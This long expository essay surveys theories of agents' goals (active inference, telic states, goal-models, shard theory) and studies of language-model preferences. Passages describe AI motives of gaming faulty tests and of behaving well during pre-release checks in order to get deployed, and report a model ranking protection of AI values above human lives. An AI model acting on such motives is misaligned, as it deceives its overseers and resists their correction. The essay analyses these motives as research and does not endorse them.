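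Several philosophers have defended other versions. For example, the strength of Nora's desire to go could equal the probability that going is good given that she goes, which stays at 1/2. Lewis's argument therefore rules out a simple way of merging desires with beliefs, but not every way.

### Goals as expectations

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats goals as expectations about what the agent will observe. An animal that needs warmth expects to feel warm and acts to make this expectation come true.

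As Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, such an agent has a model of how its actions change the world and of what it would observe in each state. It also has a preference distribution $p^*$, which gives high probabilities to the states or observations it wants. The agent uses expected free energy to score each of its plans, which are sequences of actions that this literature calls policies. Leaving out the terms that reward the agent for improving its model, the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ is

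$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H(p(o\mid s))\big]$$

where $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the probability that the agent gives to observing $o$ if it follows the plan. The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent expects to observe and what it prefers to observe. The other term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observation would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state $s$. The entropy $H$ measures this uncertainty. Lower scores are better, so the ambiguity term favours states in which, as *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) puts it, the agent can predict its observations well.

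*EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, gives an equivalent formula:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] - \text{information gain}$$

Information gain is how much the agent expects its observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state.

Suppose that a mouse gives a preferred probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. It can sleep in a nest that is warm on 80% of nights or in one that is warm on 50%. The preference terms for the two nests are

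$$-(0.8\ln 0.9 + 0.2\ln 0.1) \approx 0.54 \qquad -(0.5\ln 0.9 + 0.5\ln 0.1) \approx 1.20$$

so the mouse should choose the first nest if only this term matters. Information gain doesn't change the choice. If the mouse can feel exactly how warm a nest is, going there removes all its uncertainty, which is worth 0.50 for the first nest and 0.69 for the second. The full scores are then about 0.04 and 0.51.

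### Whether log-probabilities are utilities

One could object that $\ln p^*(o)$ is just a utility. *EcoNet* labels the preference term "expected utility". In the example, warmth has a utility of about −0.11 and cold a utility of about −2.30. We can also turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a preference distribution by making each preferred probability proportional to $e^{U(o)}$. The mouse at the fork gave its four outcomes utilities of 10, 8, 0 and −2. These become preferred probabilities of about 0.88 for cheese with dry feet, 0.12 for cheese with wet feet, and almost zero for the outcomes without cheese.

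This objection is right about the preference term but not about the whole formula. Suppose there is also a nest that is warm every night.

| Nest | Preference term | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm every night | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Warm on 80% of nights | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Warm on 50% of nights | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The mouse prefers the nest that is cold one night in five to the one that is always warm. A nest that was warm on exactly 90% of nights would be better still, with a score of zero, because the mouse's expectations would match its preferences. No utility function over warmth and cold can produce this ranking. The expected utility of an unreliable nest is an average of the utilities of warmth and cold, so it cannot be higher than the utility of warmth.

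If the preferred probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the nest that is always warm would score 0.01 and the 80% nest about 0.43, so the mouse would choose constant warmth. This change only widens the utility gap between warmth and cold from 2.2 to 4.6. In decision theory, rescaling utilities this way never changes a choice, but it does here because the agent weighs its preferences against information, which has a fixed scale.

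Active inference therefore predicts that an agent with weak preferences will give up some of what it prefers to get information, even if it has no use for that information. A defender of utility functions could reply that the information is part of the outcome, but redefining outcomes this way always has drawbacks. It is also hard to believe that a real mouse that knew all three nests would choose the 80% one just to find out each night whether the nest is warm. Either the mouse strongly prefers warmth or this part of the formula is wrong about mice.

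The way a designer specifies an agent's preferences can also change the world model the agent learns. Torresan and colleagues gave four simulated agents the same navigation task on a grid. The agents' goals were either soft or hard, depending on how strongly the agent wanted to reach the target, and came with or without intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions moved them around the grid.

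### The dark room

Active inference developed from the idea that organisms act to reduce surprise, meaning the improbability of what they sense. Critics objected that an animal could do this best by finding a dark, unchanging room and staying there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

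Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its senses. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 5% at any moment. Each moment in the dark has a surprise of $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, compared with 0.05 for a moment in the light, even if the darkness never changes, so the animal should leave. Some animals live in caves, and Friston says evolution has shaped their models to suit life there.

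Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this makes the theory true by definition. If any model is allowed, we can explain why an animal leaves a dark room by saying it expected light, and why it stays by saying it expected darkness. But if we rule out such expectations, the theory predicts that every animal will look for a dark room. Friston accepts that the theory contains a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit survive and we call survivors fit. Clark, the philosopher, thinks it is still an open question how much of the human mind the principle explains directly.

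In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply differently to Sun and Firestone's later version of the objection. They argue that an agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period has a reason to explore now, even if exploring is surprising at first. Expected free energy includes this reason as information gain, and models based on it make testable predictions, such as where people will look next. Sun and Firestone had pointed out that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, with no obvious long-term benefit. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of such behaviour, and describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis itself.

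Curiosity gets the animal out of the room as long as there is something left to discover. Once it knows its surroundings well, only its preference distribution can keep it from going back. The answer to the objection therefore depends on where that distribution comes from and whether it is really a belief.

### Beliefs that must resist evidence

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum) argues that two theories share the same name. In the older one, the agent has only predictions, some of which are optimistic and resist revision. A hungry animal keeps predicting a full stomach, and the mismatch with what it senses drives it to look for food. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true.

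This theory does merge beliefs and desires, but it has trouble explaining how an agent learns what is worth wanting. Junker and colleagues take this problem from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose someone drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". Ordinary evidence must not change this prediction, or a long spell of thirst without water would count against it and the person would stop looking for water. Yet it must change as soon as they learn the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would need similar exceptions for every other situation that might matter. A Humean can simply say that the person's desire for this water disappears while their other beliefs stay the same.

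The newer theory, which uses expected free energy, avoids the problem by storing preferences separately. Its standard models have one matrix for what the agent expects to observe in each state, another for how its actions change the state, and a third for the outcomes it prefers. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but only ever finds blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They conclude that this agent effectively has desires, even though active inference researchers speak of replacing value with prior belief. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) also argues that active inference is compatible with the everyday distinction between beliefs and desires.

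One way to merge beliefs and goals again is to have the agent learn its preferences the same way it learns its beliefs. Noor Sajid and colleagues simulated such an agent, which came to prefer whatever it observed most often. If it met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that they like spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of their life. Robinson and Berridge's rats, by contrast, never learned to like salt solution from repeated squirts of it.

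So active inference either merges beliefs with goals and has difficulty explaining how preferences change, or separates beliefs from goals again to explain those changes. The separated version includes desires, as expected utility theory does, but values information differently.

### Coffee on the way to the park

A theory can make an agent's description of the world depend on its goals, rather than turn those goals into beliefs. The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti held that people group things together because they serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink of water may count very different objects as cups. *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, by Nadav Amir, Stas Tiomkin and Angela Langdon, gives this idea a mathematical form.

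An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, $h = o_1, a_1, \dots, o_n, a_n$. A goal $g$ is a preference between probability distributions over experiences. If the agent likes two distributions equally, they are equivalent, written $A \sim_g B$. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of equivalent distributions. The full set of states is

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

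where $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ contains every distribution over experiences, and dividing by $\sim_g$ means grouping the equivalent ones. The agent's preferences therefore determine what counts as a different state in the first place.

Suppose someone can walk to the park by any of six routes. If they only want to reach the park, all six routes are equally good and belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café belong to a different state from those that don't. Strictly speaking, the states contain probability distributions over routes, such as "a café route half the time", but the principle is the same.

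To learn, the agent needs to know how far its current behaviour is from the state it wants. Its policy $\pi$, together with the environment, determines a distribution $P_\pi$ over experiences. The telic distance from the policy to a state $S_i$ is

$$R = \min_{P \in S_i} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\pi)$$

By Sanov's theorem, the probability that a sample of $N$ experiences looks as if it came from $S_i$ falls roughly as $e^{-NR}$. Suppose two of the six routes pass a café and the walker chooses at random. If the wanted state is "coffee on every walk", the distance $R$ is $-\ln(1/3) \approx 1.10$. The chance of passing a café on five walks in a row is $(1/3)^5 = e^{-5R}$, or about 0.4%.

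The agent then finds $P_i^*$, the distribution in the wanted state that is closest to its present behaviour, and changes the parameters $\theta$ of its policy to reduce the distance:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}$$

The derivative measures how fast the distance $R$ changes as $\theta$ changes, with $P_i^*$ held fixed. If $\theta$ is the probability of taking a café route, the derivative is $-1/\theta$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, that probability rises from 0.33 to 0.48 and then to 0.59. If the walker only wants to reach the park, the distance is already zero and the policy does not change. The walker never receives a reward for coffee, since the rule depends only on the distance between what they do and what they want to do.

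Goals of this kind can lead to choices that no utility function over single outcomes would favour. Suppose one lever wins 70% of the time and another 30%. An agent that wants to win as often as possible should always pull the better lever, and can expect seven wins in ten. But if its goal is to average six wins in ten, it should pull the better lever only 75% of the time. The paper's appendix analyses a similar game and compares the result to probability matching, the human tendency to divide choices between options instead of always taking the best one. This comparison is weak evidence for telic states, because the proportion depends on the chosen target. With a target of five wins in ten, the agent would divide its pulls equally.

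The theory also has a problem when it allows for agents that cannot detect small differences. It proposes that two distributions are equivalent if their chances of producing the desired result differ by no more than some amount, such as 0.1. A 30% chance of coffee is then equivalent to a 38% chance, and a 38% chance to a 46% chance, but 30% is not equivalent to 46%. Because this kind of equivalence isn't transitive, it can't divide the distributions into separate states. The paper's simulation avoids the problem by using fixed thresholds.

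In that simulation, an agent takes 30 random steps along a corridor. It wants to finish in a region on the right and avoid one on the left, and it can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the region on the right moves further away, the agent can no longer reach it with one change of policy. The learning algorithm then adds an intermediate state to the agent's goal, ranked between where it is and where it wants to be. Similarly, a chess player can seldom plan a checkmate during the opening, so aiming to control the centre is more useful. Decision theory can treat the centre as a means to checkmate, but it doesn't predict that an agent's limits will change its preferences, as they do in the simulation.

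The evidence from animals does not yet test these more distinctive claims. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) analysed the behaviour of rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar solution. The wells differed in how much they delivered or how soon. The researchers modelled each rat's goal as a weighted sum of preferences for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and looked for the weights that best fitted its behaviour. Real rats had greater weights for larger amounts and shorter delays than simulated rats that chose at random, but no greater weight for either side. An ordinary utility function could also add up these preferences.

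A better test would look at what an agent fails to distinguish. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* predicts that the brain will represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the agent prefers one of them. According to the paper, the senses will still register other differences, such as the difference between two hand movements towards the same button, but the brain's responses should become more alike at higher levels of processing. A utility function makes no such prediction, because it can give two outcomes the same number whether or not the agent represents them as different.

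### A model of the finished cathedral

Telic states require an agent to rank every possible distribution of experiences. Richard Ngo doubts that agents usually have such a ranking. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate because he doesn't know what a world model is.

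He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, but typical ones depend only on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed conception of how its parts should fit together. But they may not be able to use this conception to score a very different cathedral, or to decide whether to accept a 60% chance of one flawed design over a 40% chance of another.

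This account predicts that the architect will reliably notice when an arch is wrong and know how to correct it, but will give hesitant or inconsistent answers about gambles between buildings that are far from the ideal. A utility function instead implies a definite answer to every such question, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent to compare any two options. Goal-models also explain how an agent can get closer to its goal, because the goal and the agent's beliefs both describe a world and can be more or less alike. Ngo supports these claims with examples but no experiments.

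He connects goal-models with a distinction by the AI researcher Abram Demski between selection and control. In selection, an agent evaluates several candidates and picks one, whereas in control it keeps adjusting a single course of action. For example, a rocket following a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself if not, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. One could predict the same corrections by describing the rocket as maximising a utility that falls with distance from the target. But this description also predicts that the rocket would choose the nearest miss if it could no longer hit the target, and it may have no way of choosing between misses.

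Control works best when the agent is already near its goal. A chief executive can try to keep a company growing steadily, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive first has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that this selection, which seems to direct control, is itself part of a larger process of control, in which people try to maintain their identities. Someone who thinks of themselves as successful, for example, picks plans that fit this view and avoids evidence against it.

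A reader of Ngo's essay objected that the student's choice still counts as control in Demski's sense, because the student can pursue only one career and has to predict how it will go. A closer example of selection would be a dancer who learned six dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the one the coach liked best. The student relies more on a world model, having to predict an entire career, while the dancer needs only to assume that the competition judges will have similar taste to the coach.

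Another reader asked where identities come from. The reply was that new identities fit with older ones, and that the earliest depend on what the brain's chemistry once rewarded. If so, goal-models cannot replace an account of why events matter to an agent, although they may explain how it pursues something that already matters to it.

### Acting as a winner would

One reader of *On Goal-Models* suggested decision transformers as a simple example of an agent that works from a model of success. These AI systems learn to predict what happens in records of agents acting, such as Atari games. To make one play, a user specifies that the player eventually wins, and the system predicts what such a player would do next and takes that action. It has no utility function, doesn't learn while it plays, and can't necessarily report how likely it is to win. It still plays fairly well and needs little computation.

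Its choices can nevertheless differ sharply from those of an agent that maximises its chance of winning. Suppose that 90% of the mice in a set of records turned left and found cheese half the time, while the other 10% turned right and found it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a mouse that found cheese had turned left is

$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{cheese}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.85$$

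Most mice in these records turned left, so most of those that found cheese had turned left too. A decision transformer that learned the records perfectly would therefore turn left about 85% of the time, although turning right is clearly better. It would find cheese on about 55% of its attempts, barely more than the 53% in the records.

The system can also confuse what the recorded agents knew with what their actions caused. Suppose the cheese was on each side equally often, and the mice could smell it and always turned towards it. Every recorded turn succeeded, but if the records don't include smells, the decision transformer will turn at random and find the cheese only half the time.

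Another problem comes from how the decision transformer predicts its own later actions. Suppose the left arm has one dish, which contains cheese half the time, and the right arm leads to three dishes, with cheese always in the same one. The recorded mice took each arm equally often but picked at random among the three dishes, so only a third of those that went right found cheese. The decision transformer will go left 60% of the time, even though it would always find cheese if it went right. It would choose the correct dish there because no other choice ever led to cheese.

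Decision transformers are quite Humean in one respect, because the goal can change while the beliefs stay the same. If the user replaces "the player wins" with "the player loses", the same predictions produce a system that tries to lose. But the goal and the beliefs about what actions lead to do not fully determine what the system does. Two systems with the same goal and the same beliefs about where each turn leads can act differently because one learned from mice that usually turned left and the other from mice that usually turned right.

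The same reader thinks that people often make this substitution too, asking what someone would normally do in their position instead of what would work best. Correcting the mistake about later actions means searching through possible sequences of actions, which can take a lot of computation. If the system also knew what each action causes and always took the one most likely to lead to a win, it would act exactly like an agent whose utility function gives 1 to winning and 0 to losing.

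## Motives and preferences that change with context

People often value winning more in some situations than in others. Someone may play chess to win against a rival but try to lose against a small child. A context-dependent utility function $U(s,c)$ can represent this by giving the state $s$ of winning a high value when the context $c$ is a game against a rival, and a low value when it is a game against a child. A function that values winning equally in every situation is the special case in which changing $c$ makes no difference.

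It is useful to test how well preferences measured in one context predict the agent's choices in another. Whether the function stays constant across contexts is less informative, because anyone can make it constant again by counting "beating a child" as a separate outcome.

### Motives that switch on and off

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how learning could produce such an agent. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. The person gradually acquires a motive that influences their decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such a motive a shard and think human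 values consist of many shards.

The theory may also apply to AI. In a 2023 episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would coherently optimise a utility function or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

One simple way to connect shards with $U(s,c)$ is to give each motive $i$ its own utility function $u_i$ and a weight $w_i$ that depends on the context:

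$$U(s,c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,u_i(s)$$

Suppose a mouse's food motive gives eating in the open a value of 10, its safety motive gives it a value of −20, and both give staying in the nest a value of 0. The food motive always has a weight of 1, but the safety motive has a weight of 0 unless the mouse smells a cat, which raises it to 1. Eating in the open is therefore worth 10 without the smell and −10 with it.

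A fixed utility function could explain this switch too, because the smell also makes an attack more likely. But when there is no smell, a mouse that always valued safety would still choose the nest further from the cat's basket if the two nests were otherwise equally good, while the mouse with the dormant safety motive wouldn't care which one it got.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) describes a company that pursues profit but would stop its normal work to help if a disaster struck its own neighbourhood. It donates none of its profits to relief elsewhere and doesn't even prepare for a local disaster, though it would do at least one of these if it were balancing profit against disaster relief. He contrasts this if-else compromise between goals with a weighted compromise, in which an agent always pursues both and trades one off against the other. Similarly,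 someone who keeps their job and their political activism separate may miss an easy way to use one to help the other.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely if-else and weighted compromises were to feature prominently in the goals of a hypothetical AI that could automate research engineering. An AI could have both kinds at once. Kokotajlo gave 80% to if-else compromises and 40% to weighted ones. One colleague gave each kind 90%, and the other gave each 80%. They describe these numbers as guesses.

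### Counting utility functions

A counting argument seems to show that AI systems will probably have context-dependent utilities. Suppose an agent can reach three states and gives each one a value of 0 or 1. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to do this if the context makes no difference. If there are two contexts and the values can differ between them, there are $2^6 = 64$ ways, of which only 8 are constant. In general, with $n$ states, $m$ contexts and $k$ possible values, the constant functions make up a fraction

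$$\frac{k^n}{k^{nm}} = k^{-n(m-1)}$$

of the total. With ten contexts instead of two, there are still 8 constant functions, but more than a billion functions altogether. The context could include everything an agent observes and remembers, so the fraction soon becomes negligible. Since AI systems start training with random settings, the argument goes, their values will almost certainly vary with context unless training removes the variation.

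The count is correct, but we can infer little about trained systems from it unless we know which functions training favours. Suppose a learning process halves a function's chance of being learned for every value the function has to store. A constant function stores three values, so each has a weight of 1/8, and all 8 have a total weight of 1. The other 56 functions store six values each, so their total weight is 56/64, or 0.875, and the process is slightly more likely to produce a constant function than a varying one. With ten contexts the chances are almost exactly equal, although varying functions outnumber constant ones by more than a hundred million to one.

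Nobody has shown that neural networks have exactly this bias towards simplicity, but they must have some similar bias. Most rules that correctly sort a set of training photographs into cats and dogs would sort new photographs more or less at random. A trained network sorts new photographs well because training doesn't pick among those rules at random.

A better argument for context-dependence is that training may reward agents with fixed goals and agents with context-dependent goals equally. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching room D, and the best route goes through rooms A, B and C. From the start, one agent wants to reach D and plans the route. The other wants B when it is in A, C when it is in B, and D when it is in C. Both take the same route every time, so they get the same reward. If someone then opens a door from A straight to D, the first agent should use it, while the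 second may still walk to B.

The second agent doesn't have to plan, but it needs a separate want for each room, whereas the planner needs one goal and a map. The list of wants is probably shorter for a route through three rooms, but the planner could well be simpler with a thousand rooms and many possible starting points, particularly if it needs the map for other tasks anyway.

### When tastes change on the way

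If an agent's goals change with context, the argument that it will pursue convergent subgoals, such as survival and resources, seems to weaken. An AI might gather money to make paperclips, then no longer want paperclips once it is rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, has replied to a related objection that it doesn't matter whether such an AI wants one thing or a hundred. This is a good answer to the claim that the danger comes from having only one goal, but it doesn't address changing goals, because an agent with a hundred fixed goals still has a constant utility function.

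The maze with four dishes can make the disagreement more precise. One dish lies to the left and three to the right, and a mouse with random but stable tastes prefers the right arm in three cases out of four. Now suppose the mouse knows that its tastes will change at random on the way, whichever arm it takes. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then by its present tastes, the expected utility of going right is the average of the three dishes there. The dish on the left is better than that average half the time, so the mouse is no longer more likely to prefer the right arm.

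But the mouse might want to satisfy the tastes it will have later. By those tastes, on average, the left dish is worth 1/2 and the best of the three on the right is worth 3/4, so the mouse should always go right. Changing tastes therefore remove this subgoal only if the mouse judges the future by its present tastes.

Such a mouse has a reason to stop its tastes from changing. If it could, the best dish on the right would be worth 3/4 on average by its present tastes, instead of 1/2. Capable agents can foresee such losses and find ways to prevent them, as Ulysses did with the rope, which is one reason to expect them to become more consistent. According to Grace's argument about waste, an agent's makers and competitors may also push it towards consistency.

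Neither pressure necessarily makes an agent's utility function constant. A parent who is playful at home and strict at work may not want to be the same in both places, and may even want to protect the difference. The pressures apply only to changes that the agent would regret from its present point of view, or that make it undo its own work.

### Which motives survive training

The behavioral selection model is a way to predict which motives training will strengthen. Researchers work out what behaviour each possible motive would cause, then whether that behaviour would increase the motive's influence. Suppose developers train an AI on 1,000 coding tasks and reward it whenever its code passes a test, but the tests for 50 tasks are faulty, so correct code fails them.

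| Motive | Passes on 950 sound tests | Passes on 50 faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | 950 | 0 |
| Pass tests | 950 | 50 |
| Write correct code, but satisfy a faulty test when there is one | 950 | 50 |
| Get deployed, in order to make paperclips later | 950 | 50 |

Only the developers' intended motive, in the first row, earns less than full reward. Training can't distinguish between the other three by reward, although they would lead to very different behaviour later. On a task with no tests, for example, an AI with the mixed motive in the third row would write correct code, while an AI that only wanted to pass tests would have no goal to pursue.

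A context-dependent motive has an advantage in training because it only has to produce rewarded behaviour in the situations that activate it. Developers who use a few kinds of reward could therefore produce an AI with a separate motive for each. But if training includes tasks that none of these motives fit, a more general motive, such as seeking reward, will do better on them and gain influence over the AI's behaviour. More varied training should thus favour broader motives.

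Developers also test an AI before releasing it, and retrain it if they catch it exploiting faulty tests. This works against the motives in the second and third rows. An AI that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well during these checks, so the checks may remove that motive less often.

Factors other than reward also influence which motives an AI learns. Training can't strengthen a trick that the AI never tries, and some motives may be easier for a network to learn than others. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner. It had apparently learned to go to the top right and look for cheese only once there. Seeking cheese everywhere would have earned just as much reward in training, so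 reward can't explain why the network learned one motive instead of the other.

A list of context-dependent motives can describe any behaviour if it contains a separate motive for every situation, much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. The model makes predictions only when researchers keep the list short and say in advance what activates each motive.

### Utilities from forced choices

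Much of the evidence that language models have a consistent utility function comes from asking them to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which they preferred, and repeated each question with the order reversed. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

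$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

The larger models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, so a money pump would rarely work on them. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as decision theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

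Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have intended. To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$ with the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and found the quantities at which two goods were equally valuable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the two curves have $a = 1$, this corresponds to a gap of only 2.3 between their values of $b$, and closing that gap by 0.9 would reduce the rate from ten to about four. Exchange rates can therefore change a lot when utilities change only a little.

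One result from Mazeika and colleagues fits poorly with a constant utility function. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later followed a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum $A$ due in $t$ months is worth $A/(1+kt)$. If $k$ is 0.1, then $1,300 in four months is worth about $929, so the model should take $1,000 now. But if both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 and the $1,300 is worth $500, so it should prefer to wait for the $1,300. An agent that recalculated these values each month would change its mind as the first payment approached. The study only compared immediate payments with later ones, so it did not observe such a reversal.

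*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds that models rarely make circular choices. It uses the fact that when a model has to answer with a single token, it chooses option $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where $z_a$ is the score the network gives that answer. Economists use the same formula for people's choices, with utilities in place of scores. The match in itself doesn't show that a model has preferences, since these scores exist even when the model is choosing between punctuation marks. The better evidence is that the scores from separate menus rarely conflict. The paper also reports that some choices failed to stay the same when they should have, and that further training could reduce these failures.

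Preferences can also be stable when researchers repeat the same procedure. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a model's utilities for different tasks correlated at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. The model preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

This evidence shows that a single function can summarise a model's choices in one setting, but not that the same function applies in another. If a model chooses $x$ over $y$ 90% of the time in one context and 30% in another, pooling equal numbers of answers from each gives 60%. The fitted utilities will then describe a mild preference for $x$ with some noise, although the model strongly prefers $x$ in the first context and $y$ in the second.

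### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the task a model was doing when it made its choices. They told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave it no writing task. The model could reason briefly before choosing. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama, and collected over 1.2 million choices.

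In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as which has "better vibes", and two objective ones, democracy and life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests (40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones).

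They also checked whether smaller changes would have the same effect on the larger Llama model.

| What changed | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Randomness of the model's sampling | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the threshold used, about 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance, so sampling randomness had no detectable effect. The writing task clearly had an effect, and it was systematic. All five models moved towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script and towards those in the Global North when given no writing task. Leaving out the task therefore doesn't reveal a model's general preferences, because having no task is another context with its own bias.

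A second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, and threats to the AI itself. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but a high correlation is easy to get when outcomes range from a nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The order was less stable within narrower groups of outcomes. For one model, Qwen, the rankings of outcomes about human life correlated at only 0.42 between the two most different contexts. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

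Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates between outcomes by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Some choices still changed in important ways. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

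These results show that no constant utility function over the 50 outcomes exactly describes any of the five models. Such a function would still predict that a model prefers saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to debt, but it would be unreliable for close choices and for prices. Claude was the most sensitive to context in both experiments, and the smaller Llama model the least. Five models provide only weak evidence of a trend, but as models become more capable, their choices could become more consistent within each context and differ more between contexts.

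The models' utility could be constant if they always want to write what suits the audience. A journalist and a video blogger with identical values would also write differently. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly models people's underlying priorities separately from the process that turns those priorities into answers. If only that process varies, one set of priorities could explain every context. But those priorities would then be about pleasing readers, and we could learn little about what the model values from the exchange rates between lives.

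Some dependence on context is also reasonable, such as wanting better chocolate for a birthday than for an ordinary afternoon. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), language models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the situation suggested pleasure instead of practical use, for example because the purchase was a special treat. People show similar effects.

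The variation may also have limits. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They attribute a model's answer to its trained parameters, the prompt and any reasoning it does first. Each model's answers varied from query to query but stayed around a centre characteristic of that model. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country in the survey.

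That comparison may make the models look more rigid than they are. The people of a country differ from one another, whereas each model is a single system answering many times, so we would expect its answers to vary less. It would be fairer to compare each model with one person who answered the survey repeatedly. Still, if a model's answers vary only to a limited extent around a stable centre, that would explain why the broad rankings of Trhlik and colleagues persisted while the finer ones did not.

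### Offering a model what it prefers

A utility function is supposed to guide an agent's actions as well as its answers about which outcome is better. Suppose that extra effort raises an agent's chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points but uses up 5 units of utility. If the agent values the prize at 100, the higher chance of winning adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of expected utility, so it should make the extra effort. If it values the prize at 10, the higher chance adds only 1 unit, so it should not.

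Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven language models. They first fitted each model's utilities in four domains (people of different religions, people of different countries, animal species and political policies). The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit, so the preferences were at least as orderly as in earlier work.

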